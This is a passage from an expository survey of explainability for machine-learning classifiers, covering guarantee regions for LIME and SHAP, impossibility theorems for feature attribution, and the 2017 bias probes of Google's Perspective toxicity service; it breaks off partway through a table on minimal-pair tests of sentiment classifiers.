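In an artificial test, the region where an explanation holds shrinks as the number of features grows, even though its coefficients are no less accurate. The model's output rises with a slope of 1 in every feature, while the explanation has a slope of 0.75. With one feature, the explanation's error reaches the limit of 0.25 at a distance of 1. With ten features the errors add up, so the explanation fails once every feature has moved by 0.1, and with 10,000 features it fails at 0.0001. In ten dimensions,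 a cube that extends 0.1 in each direction has one ten-billionth of the volume of a cube that extends 1.

On two image datasets and two tabular ones, LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually reproduced the model's output exactly at the explained input but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it than LIME did. LIME was often slightly off at the input but stayed acceptable farther away. For one credit applicant, though, LIME's accuracy was below 0.75 even at the input, so it had no region, while SHAP had one. Dhurandhar and colleagues also recomputed LIME explanations for other applicants in the credit data. Explanations for applicants inside a certified region shared on average 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, against 77% for applicants outside, a fairly small difference.

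A cube is equally wide in every direction, so it understates how far an explanation holds if the explanation is accurate for large changes in one feature but only small changes in another. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) search for boxes whose sides can differ in length. They require 99% confidence that the explanation matches the model in at least 99% of a box's volume, so they must test at least 459 random points in the box and find no failures.

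They prove that getting close to the largest possible box can take a number of model runs that grows like $\binom{D}{D/2}$, where $D$ is the number of features. This coefficient is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for thirty. Their algorithm instead looks for a large box that may not be the largest. It first finds how far each feature can vary alone, then combines features step by step, searching only within the limits it has already found.

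Knowing the region where an explanation holds can reveal that the explanation is misleading. Havasi and colleagues took linear explanations that gave a feature zero weight and compared two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. A reader could not tell the models apart from the weights alone, but on all five datasets the box marking the region usually extended much farther along that feature for the model that ignored it.

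A weakness of these guarantees is that they measure volume without accounting for how common the inputs are. An explanation could hold in 99% of a box and still fail for most real cases there, if those cases lie in the remaining 1%. None of the experiments used text, and it is not obvious what a box around a sentence would be, since there is no word halfway between "hate" and "like". Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in the compressed representation that a neural network can learn from the data. This would give a well-defined box, but many points in it might not correspond to any natural sentence.

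*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposed separately certifying the region where a model's predictions are reliable and the region where its explanations stay faithful and stable. These regions may not coincide, and the worrying case is where the predictions are still certified but the explanations no longer match the model.

### From sampled inputs to unseen ones

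Some methods avoid made-up inputs by fitting their simple formula to real ones. To explain a decision about one loan applicant, they take a fixed sample of applicants and give more weight to those who resemble her. LIME can generate as many altered copies as it needs, but these methods have only their sample, so the formula might fit it by luck and fail on the next applicant. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on how much worse such explanations can fit unseen inputs than the sample, averaged over many explanations.

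The usual way to measure local accuracy is to explain an input and test the explanation on points around it, whether or not such points could occur. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues reverse the order. They draw a real input $x$ from the data distribution $D$, choose a point $x'$ near it, and check how well the explanation made at $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$. The average squared error is the *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity*:

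$$\text{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\left[\left(f(x)-g_{x'}(x)\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_x$ is the distribution of points near $x$. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower values are better. The explained points may be artificial, but the points used for testing are always real.

One of their examples, with a number filled in, shows why this matters. Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-10\,x_1x_2^2$, and let the second feature be 0 throughout the data, so that the model outputs $x_1$ on real inputs. If we draw artificial points around the origin, with both features following a standard normal distribution, and fit a linear formula to them, the first feature gets a coefficient of −9. If we fit the formula to real points, the coefficient is 1, which correctly predicts the model's outputs on real data.

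Fitting to real points has the opposite weakness. If we add a third feature that always equals the first but that the model ignores, the formulas $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1+2x_3$ all match the model perfectly on the data, so mirrored neighbourhood fidelity cannot show which feature the model uses. Shapley values raised much the same choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

For a sample $S$ of $m$ real inputs, the bound has the form

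$$\text{MNF on unseen inputs}\;\le\;\text{MNF on }S\;+\;O\left(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}_S\ln m\right).$$

The quantity $\mathcal{R}_S$ measures how well the simple formulas could fit pure noise on the sample, and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the sampled inputs overlap, from 1 if they all coincide to $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap. With 10,000 inputs, and leaving out constants and the logarithm, the last term is about 0.01 with complete overlap and about 1 with none. Without overlap, a larger sample does not help. In a less technical account, *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, Nagarajan and Li (2021) explain that a tiny neighbourhood contains very few of the sampled inputs, so a formula fitted to those few is unlikely to suit others nearby.

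Li and colleagues tested this on several tabular datasets, fitting explanations on half of the held-out data and testing them on the other half. In most cases the gap between the two halves narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the bound predicts. At moderate widths $\rho_S$ grew only about as fast as $m^{0.2}$, slowly enough for the bound to be useful. For images, however, Li and colleagues expect practical neighbourhoods to have almost no overlap, which would make the bound trivial. The same is probably true of text, because few sentences in a collection are close variants of one another.

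The unseen inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample. The proof uses the average error on $S$ to estimate the average error over $D$, which works only because $S$ consists of independent draws from $D$. If the new inputs come from another source, the proof sets no limit on their average error. Suppose that, in the example above, new inputs have a second feature of 1. The model outputs $-9x_1$, while the explanation still predicts $x_1$. Testing on the original distribution could not have revealed this problem, because the explanation matched the model on every input there.

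The result also does not guarantee that any particular explanation is good, and a crafted input is especially likely to get a bad one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that where real data are scarce, this kind of explanation mostly reflects how the model behaves on the nearest common inputs, and may have little to do with how it behaves at the explained point. They say this could matter in disease diagnosis, where rare cases can be the important ones. Explaining a strange sentence by fitting a formula to ordinary reviews would have the same problem.

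### What an outsider can check

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider people who can't run the model themselves. A company uses a model to screen job applicants and gives each applicant a decision and an explanation. The applicants don't trust the company, so they give an auditor their data, the decisions and the explanations with their regions. The auditor can't submit invented applicants to the model, and must use this data to estimate how many of the company's explanations have a local loss above some tolerance $\gamma$.

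To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in its region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, it takes about a million records to expect even one. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest local mass of any of the explanations, and $\epsilon$ the error allowed in the estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of records needed is at least

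$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},\quad\text{and at most about}\quad \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon^2},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants and the second expression leaves out logarithmic factors. With fewer records than the first expression, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The lower limit holds even for explanations as simple as anchors. For small $\epsilon$, both expressions grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the smallest region about doubles the work.

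When there are many features, regions tend to contain very little of the population. If a region keeps each of twenty unrelated features within the middle half of its range, it contains $0.5^{20}$ of the population, or about one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which accurate linear explanations cannot avoid this. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model labels the middle sphere negative and the other two positive. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either every linear rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, which in twenty dimensions is less than one in a billion.

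They believe explanations of real image classifiers are just as local, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph would hardly predict the label of another. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further theoretical support to the negative result for anchors.

The limits apply to readers who see only a researcher's published examples and explanations, but not to the researcher herself, who can run the classifier on as many variants of a crafted sentence as she likes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an effective auditor would need more access to the model. They add that passing such an audit would still not show that the explanations are honest in other respects.

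### Accurate nearby or useful further away

The choice of region can change the content of an explanation as well as its accuracy. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They explained its output at one point by fitting linear surrogates to 2,000 random points within circles of different sizes. The first feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle but negative for smaller ones, where the surrogates matched the network better. A user would therefore conclude that the feature raises or lowers the score depending on the radius, which most explanations do not mention.

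A rule of fixed complexity generally becomes less accurate as its region grows. A more complicated rule, such as a deeper decision tree, can recover some accuracy but may be hard to understand. Later work found the same pattern with other methods. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), both guaranteed and measured accuracy improved as explanations became more local, except on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, where the model seemed to have little local structure for a linear formula to capture. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that raising the confidence required of anchors makes them longer and lowers their coverage. Its own method, which takes rules from a decision tree fitted to the model, had higher coverage at higher confidence but sometimes returns no rule.

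The last few percent of precision also matter in theory. Günther and colleagues use a strict standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. They prove that an anchor with a precision below 100% rules out nothing if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree could behave in any way on a finite set of test inputs while the anchor still had 95% precision over the whole region. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, and so is one with lower precision if the tree's depth has a known limit. Like their other results, this one concerns the worst possible model.

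A broader claim needs an explanation that holds over a larger region, where a simple rule will probably make more mistakes. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates at a range of radii, instead of assuming that one radius is right, and repeating each fit on fresh samples to see how much of the variation is noise. In their example, the coefficients changed little between the two smallest circles. The full range of fits would also show a user roughly how far from the point the first feature's coefficient changes sign.

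## Can attribution scores predict what happens when the input changes?

A linear surrogate is a formula, so anyone can apply it to a nearby point and compare the result with the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give only one number per feature, but people still use these numbers to predict the effect of a change. A loan applicant who sees a large negative score for her savings will probably expect more savings to help, and she may ignore a feature whose score is near zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither inference is reliable. For many kinds of model, including ordinary neural networks, a rule that predicts the effect of a change from these scores alone may be no better than random guessing.

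### Turning the user's question into a test

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that "understanding a model" has no clear meaning until someone says what they want to know. They consider two questions about what a model does when feature $j$ of an input $x$ changes by at most $\delta$. An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. A developer may want to know whether the model responds to the feature at all, for example whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

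Each question becomes a hypothesis test. For the developer, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant while the feature moves between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. Given the attribution scores, the test rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Its *specificity* is the probability that it keeps a true null hypothesis, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it rejects a false one. Both are 1 for a perfect test. A test that ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and the two add up to 1 whatever the rejection rate.

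The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its average output over the baselines:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right],$$

where $\Phi_j(f)$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of baselines. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would earn alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their users generally regard as advantages.

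The proof also needs two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near $x$ and another way farther off. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, can represent them. The baselines must also put some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$, since otherwise changing the model farther away would not affect the scores. Then every test that uses only the scores satisfies

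$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Both quantities here are guarantees, meaning the probability of a right answer for the least favourable model in the class.

### Four models with one feature

The simplest case has one feature, a single baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(1)-f(0)$. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises at a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $x=0.75$, then falls at the same rate and passes through 1 at $x=1$. Integrated Gradients adds up B's slopes from 0 to 1, which gives $1.5-0.5=1$, the same score as for A. The table adds two more models that also change direction at 0.75.

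| Model | Shape | Score at 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily from 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 1.5, then falls | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | Rises from 0 to 1, then stays level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Falls from 1 to 0.5, then rises | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

Suppose someone sees a score of 1 and has to say whether the output is rising or falling at the input. Under any rule, they will say "falling" with some probability $q$, so they will be right about B with probability $q$ and right about A with probability $1-q$. Their average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as flipping a coin. Comparing A with C gives the same result for the developer's question. A score of zero is no safer, since model D has that score and its output changes twice as fast as A's near the input.

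The general proof follows the same plan. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and any target score, we can adjust the function outside the neighbourhood until its average over the baselines gives that score. With many features, we build the model as a sum of one-feature functions, so that linearity and completeness fix each score separately. Two models can then have identical scores for every feature while one rises and the other falls in the feature of interest, so even the complete list of scores doesn't help distinguish them.

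Attribution scores can mislead on ordinary curves as well as on these constructions, which may look contrived. Take $f(x)=x^2$, with inputs and baselines both spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 1/3, so the score at $x$ is $x^2-1/3$. At $x=0.5$ the score is negative although the curve is rising, and at $x=-0.9$ it is positive although the curve is falling. The sign of the score matches the direction of the curve for exactly half the range.

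The theorem is about features that can change by small amounts, but a similar problem arises with words, which are either in a sentence or not. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "good" *or* "beautiful" and otherwise 0, while another outputs 1 if the text contains both words and otherwise 0. For the sentence "It's good and beautiful", SHAP with word deletion gives each adjective a score of 0.5 in both classifiers. Yet deleting "beautiful" doesn't change the first classifier's output, while it changes the second's from 1 to 0.

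The scores correctly describe what happens when the single feature moves from 1 to the baseline of 0, because the output of A, B and C falls by exactly 1, which is their score. With several features, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the change in output when all the features move to the baseline together. Still, this connection to the baseline helps explain why marginal Shapley values were useful in the lending experiment by Chen and colleagues, because changing applicants' features to the average is roughly the kind of change these scores measure. The scores can't be relied on to predict the effect of a small change, because they compare the input with a distant baseline.

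### Do trained networks behave this badly?

An impossibility theorem about the worst-case model doesn't show whether the models people actually train have the same problem. To test this on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the scores with the network's true local behaviour. On wine-quality data, for example, they looked at whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they looked at whether the network responded to a feature at all.

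The tests' sensitivity and specificity generally added up to about 1, so the scores predicted little better than guessing. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but only because one answer was more common than the other. If the output rises in 70% of cases, someone who always says "rising" will be right 70% of the time without looking at the scores.

These experiments are more relevant to practice than the theorem because nobody designed the networks to mislead. They are also narrower, covering only two questions about local behaviour. A score that fails on both could still be useful for something else, such as noticing that a newsgroup classifier depends on the word "Posting".

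### Where the theorem does not apply

If the user knows that a model is linear, attribution scores are enough to predict how its output changes with the input. A feature's score in a linear model is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average baseline, so dividing the score by that distance gives the coefficient, which predicts the effect of any change in the feature exactly. This is consistent with the theorem because a linear model behaves the same way near the input and far from it.

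The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient either, because gradients don't add up to a difference in outputs and so are not complete. By definition, the gradient is right about infinitesimal changes. At an input of 1, it is −2 for model B and 0 for model C, so using it would have given the right answer to both questions. But it can be wrong about larger changes. If B's input drops from 1 to 0.25, extrapolating from the gradient of −2 gives a rise of 1.5 in the output. The output actually falls by 0.5, because the input passes the peak.

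Gradients can fail for small changes too. Günther and colleagues show this with functions that are almost linear. For example, $f(x)=x+0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from a straight line by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and 6, so at many points the gradient has the wrong sign for any change large enough to matter. They prove that gradients remain uninformative even if we know a limit on how steep the model's slope can be. Gradients become informative if we also know a limit on how fast the slope can change. If B's slope of −2 could change by at most 4 per unit of distance, for example, the output would have to keep falling for at least 0.5 beyond the input.

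The same kind of knowledge would help with Integrated Gradients. A score of 1 over the distance from 0 to 1 means the slope averages 1 over that distance. If the slope can change by at most 1 per unit, it must be at least 0.5 at the input, so the output must be rising there. This conclusion fails for Model B only because its slope jumps from 2 to −2 at the peak.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that SHAP scores can mislead even for models whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and for models that are infinitely differentiable. For example, rounding off B's peak gives a smooth curve that is never steeper than 2, but the score is still close to 1 and the output still falls at the input. To rule this out, one would need to know that the curve bends slowly compared with the distance to the baseline.

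Günther and colleagues found that whether SHAP is informative for a *generalized additive model* depends on which functions the model can use. The model's output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, and SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly. But the scores are uninformative if each function can be a decision tree of unlimited depth, because such a function can jump anywhere, so its value at one input does not restrict its values elsewhere. Limiting the depth of the trees makes SHAP informative, but the applicant may still be unable to tell from the scores whether more savings would help.

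### When a score of zero can be trusted

Data scientists often average the size of SHAP scores over many inputs and drop the features with the lowest averages. Averaging does not always solve the problem of model D, whose score is zero at one input by coincidence. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature although the feature's score is zero at every point in the data. Their data lie on a ring in two dimensions, but SHAP also evaluates the function at artificial combinations of coordinates, which often lie off the ring. The function's values at those combinations can cancel out the feature's contribution to the score at every point on the ring.

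To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compute scores for these artificial combinations too. They call the set of all combinations the *extended support*, and prove that a feature's score is zero throughout it if and only if the function ignores that feature there. In practice, a user shuffles each column of the data table separately and then runs SHAP on the shuffled table. A small but nonzero average score also gives a guarantee. If a model with $d$ features has outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average score is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. With ten features, an average score of 0.0001 guarantees an error below 0.01. The bound is too loose to be useful for larger scores or many more features. They also prove a version for KernelSHAP, the approximation that most people run.

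This is a rare case where attribution scores support a firm conclusion about changes to the input. The conclusion depends on scores from a whole population of inputs, including unnatural ones, so a score of zero for one crafted input isn't enough. Separately, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features over a whole model can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear.

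### Running the model on the change itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler method than attribution, which is to decide which change matters, make that change and run the model. Two extra runs, at 0.9 and 1.1, are enough to tell A, B, C and D apart in the table above.

A few runs could still miss a narrow spike between the tested points. To get a guarantee, the user has to know something about the model here too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose slope never exceeds $L$, and test whether it varies at a scale of $\varepsilon$ when a feature moves within $\delta$ of its current value. With $n$ runs, there is a test with

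$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

Specificity is perfect because a model that ignores the feature never gives two different outputs. With $L=2$, $\delta=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ten runs give a sensitivity of 89% and twenty give almost 99%. Attribution scores cannot improve in this way, because computing them more precisely would not separate model A from model B.

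The number of random runs needed grows quickly when many features can change at once. A bump that covers half the range of each of ten features takes up less than a thousandth of the space, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3,000 random runs. Every additional feature doubles that number. This is feasible for a small classifier but would be infeasible for hundreds of features.

The exponential computation comes from trying to rule out rare exceptions. Estimating how often exceptions occur takes far less computation, as Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) show in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They start from an explanation that picks out a few important features and keeps the model's prediction when the rest are hidden. They then restore up to $r$ of the hidden features at random and record how often the prediction stays the same, which they call the *stability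 rate*. In one of their examples, LIME picks out parts of a photograph that are enough for an image classifier to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but restoring three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef".

To estimate the stability rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the number of runs $N$ has to satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

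With 738 runs, one can estimate the stability rate, or how often the prediction stays the same, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features the input has. If the prediction stays the same in all of 59 random trials, one can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 95% of cases. Jin and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP explanations that look much alike can have quite different stability rates, so the attribution scores could not replace the extra runs.

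A short crafted sentence may not need sampling. If an explanation of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" picks out "hate" and "movie", there are only 127 ways to restore some or all of the other seven words, and a researcher can try every one. The result would be exact, but it would describe shortened sentences that no reviewer would write. To learn about natural sentences, she has to choose natural changes, such as replacing "hate" with "dislike".

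Unlike reading attribution scores, running the model on changed inputs requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant seldom has. It also requires a specific question, and people often look at attribution scores because they don't yet know what to ask. A sensible approach is to use the scores to find a suspicious word or feature, then change it to see what the model does.

### Stating which changes an explanation covers

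Someone who cannot run the model depends on its owner to report what happens when the input changes. A common kind of report is a *counterfactual explanation*, which names a change that would have led to a different decision. Günther and colleagues prove that, for complex models, such an explanation is uninformative if it describes any arbitrary input with a different outcome, because the model could return to its original decision right next to that input. The closest input with a different outcome is always informative, since every input nearer to the original one must have the original outcome. But the search methods people use in practice do not guarantee finding the closest one.

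A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), describes a loan applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, after a pay rise. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would do as well as exactly $14,000, but neither assumption follows from what the bank told her.

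Günther and colleagues propose that the bank supply the missing information on an "explanation card". They wrote one for an applicant whom a decision tree trained on German credit data had rejected because he had no savings. On the card, they advise him to save 100 Deutschmarks. They add that any larger amount will also work as long as he does not open a checking account, that his housing and other loans make no difference, and that changing jobs or having a different number of dependants might change the decision.

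A card like this gives information that attribution scores don't, but someone has to establish that each statement on it is true. This is fairly easy for a decision tree, whose branches show the exact values at which its decision changes. A neural network doesn't list these values, so the bank would have to run it many times to find the safe range, and could then usually promise only that exceptions are rare.

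## What can one hand-written sentence show about a classifier?

A single run of a model can show that an exception exists, though it takes many runs to show that exceptions are rare. If somebody claims that a classifier never labels praise as negative, one sentence of plain praise that it labels negative refutes the claim. The sentence can be made up, because the claim covers every sentence. If the claim covers only film reviews, its defender can reply that no reviewer would write that sentence.

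The same run proves that the classifier can make this mistake, but not how often or why. One mistake often refutes nothing, since developers seldom claim that a classifier is always right. A test score of 85% already allows for 15 mistakes in every hundred sentences. People publish a striking mistake because they suspect a pattern, but establishing a pattern takes more than one sentence. The pattern was real in Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, though the first example sentences gave little idea of its size or cause.

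### The Perspective probes of 2017

Perspective is a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how toxic text is. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In 2017 Wired magazine published a map of toxic commenting in the United States, based on Perspective's scores for 92 million comments, and Vermont ranked worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, read the article and began typing sentences into Perspective to see which ones it would score as toxic.

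Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" was among the phrases rated least toxic. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 13* gives the score for "I am a man" as 20%. Engadget's reporter then tried "I am a black sex worker" (89%), "I am a black trans woman with HIV" (77%), and "People will die if they kill Obamacare" (95%).

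A Jigsaw spokesperson told Engadget that Perspective was still a work in progress and that the company expected false positives, meaning harmless comments with high scores. Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, quoted a similar statement and an explanation from an anonymous person familiar with Jigsaw. This person said that phrases like "I am a gay black woman" scored high because comments containing them often also included swear words or other offensive language. Jigsaw was adding more detailed context to its training data to correct this.

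The probes showed that a harmless statement about oneself could get a very high score, which was consistent with Jigsaw's warning to expect such errors. A score of 87% does not mean that 87% of readers would object to the sentence. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, so the scores do not correspond to any real rate of toxicity. But however the scale is read, the two sentences should have had similar scores, because neither is rude.

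The comparison also doesn't show which word was responsible, because the sentences differ in three ways. One speaker is a gay black woman, and the other is described only as a man. Separating the effects of the three differences would require testing the other six combinations, such as "I am a black man" and "I am a gay woman". An attribution method could score each word in a single sentence, but the scores would depend on what the method compared that sentence with.

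Engadget suggested that Wired's map might just show where black people discuss race, LGBTQ identity and health care. The suspicion was reasonable, but whether it was right depends on how many of the 92 million comments contained such phrases and how Perspective scored those phrases within ordinary comments. A handful of short made-up sentences could not show either.

### What systematic tests added

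Jigsaw's own researchers had the training data, so they could look for the cause. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled by human raters as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on these comments had given "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

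Of the held-out test comments, 9.6% were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, the figures above imply that roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, six times the overall rate. The word "black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so only about 11% of the comments containing it were toxic. If the same cause affected West's sentence, "gay" probably mattered much more than "black", which nobody could have told from the original probes.

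Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, describes an audit of Perspective's training data that found most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were toxic. Of the terms whose frequencies Dixon and colleagues published, only "gay" clearly fits that description, so the audit may have covered a different set of comments.

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them from a list that included 51 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then computed the false positive rate for each term, and added up how far these rates differed from the overall rate:

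$$\sum_{t}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|.$$

Here $\text{FPR}$ is the share of all harmless template sentences that the classifier wrongly labels toxic, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is that share among the sentences containing the term $t$. A classifier that treats all the terms alike scores zero.

They also tested the suspected cause, an imbalance in the training data, by correcting it. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments with the affected terms were no longer more likely to be toxic than other comments. As a control, they trained other classifiers with 4,620 random passages instead. They trained ten networks of each kind, since networks trained on the same data can differ. The chosen passages lowered the total gap by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%. This is good evidence that the imbalance was part of the cause, though most of the gap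 remained.

The correction hardly changed performance on ordinary test comments. The probability that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one was 0.960 before and 0.959 after. Because comments containing "gay" were so rare, a test score could easily be high despite the problem. On the estimate above, a classifier whose only mistakes were flagging every harmless comment containing "gay" would still be right about 99.8% of the time.

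The templates could not show how often real commenters were affected either. Half of the template sentences were toxic, compared with a tenth of real comments, and few people write comments like them. Estimating that rate would require a sample of real comments that mention these groups.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* describes a smaller test of the live service, with 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" instead scored 3%. The difference is in the direction the 2017 probes had suggested, but 32% is well below 70%, a cut-off some researchers have used to call a text toxic. A moderator using that cut-off would have flagged West's sentence but not this one.

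The test also showed large differences between languages. A two-sentence comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. That comment alone cannot show whether the German version gave higher scores to comments about gay men in particular or to comments in general. Both seem to be true. AlgorithmWatch found that scores varied most between identity terms in German, and Hartmann and colleagues cite later work in which German text in general scored higher than comparable text in other languages.

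Other researchers found failures in the opposite direction, which sentences beginning "I am a" would not have revealed. VentureBeat reported that, on a purpose-built set of test cases, Perspective recognised only 66% of hate speech containing a slur. It also correctly classified at most 18.4% of comments that quoted or referred to hate speech to condemn it.

### Why the cause stayed uncertain

Several causes could produce the same score. A blog post from the language-data project ConceptNet, *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, blamed the lists of numbers that classifiers use to represent words. Programs such as word2vec learn these lists from large bodies of text, and the post argued that the lists carry negative associations with black people, Mexicans, Islam and certain first names. If so, a classifier could be biased before it is trained on any toxicity labels. Dixon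 and colleagues' experiment shows that the balance of labelled comments mattered, but it does not rule out this second cause, and they ran it on a research model rather than on the public service.

Outsiders could not run such an experiment on Perspective. When Fortune (2019) asked about racial bias, Jigsaw did not say where the people who labelled its training data came from. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the disparities can be measured but that nobody outside the company can explain them. Black American dialect might score high because of who labelled the comments, what instructions they were given, or which comments they saw.

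Anyone with access to the classifier can change words in a sentence to find out which one raised the score. Finding out why the classifier responds to that word usually requires the training data or the chance to retrain the model. These two questions are easy to confuse because both are about what "caused" the score.

### What became of Perspective

People kept using Perspective despite the bias. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Developers of language models used it to remove toxic text from training data and to grade the finished models.

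Jigsaw also retrained the classifier from time to time without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. A probe is therefore evidence only about the version its author used. The 87% from 2017 and a low score in 2026 could both be accurate, so neither would refute a claim about the other year's classifier.

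Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end on December 31, 2026, because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study it. The archive will help researchers answer questions about those texts, but it won't let them change one word in a sentence and see how the score changes.

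### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in only one respect. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 competition, "Build It Break It", that used such pairs to test sentiment classifiers for film reviews. Teams of "builders" supplied classifiers. Teams of "breakers" saw the classifiers' outputs on some sample sentences, then took real review sentences and altered each one slightly. A pair "broke" a classifier if the classifier got one sentence right and the other wrong.

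Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, contributed a pair about an actor. The original sentence was "[Bettis] has a smoldering, humorless intensity that's unnerving", which they judged negative. They changed the last word to "hilarious" and judged the result positive. The six classifiers gave these labels:

| Classifier | "Unnerving" (negative) | "Hilarious" (positive) |
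|---|---|---|
| Strawman, a simple baseline using words and word pairs | Negative | Positive |
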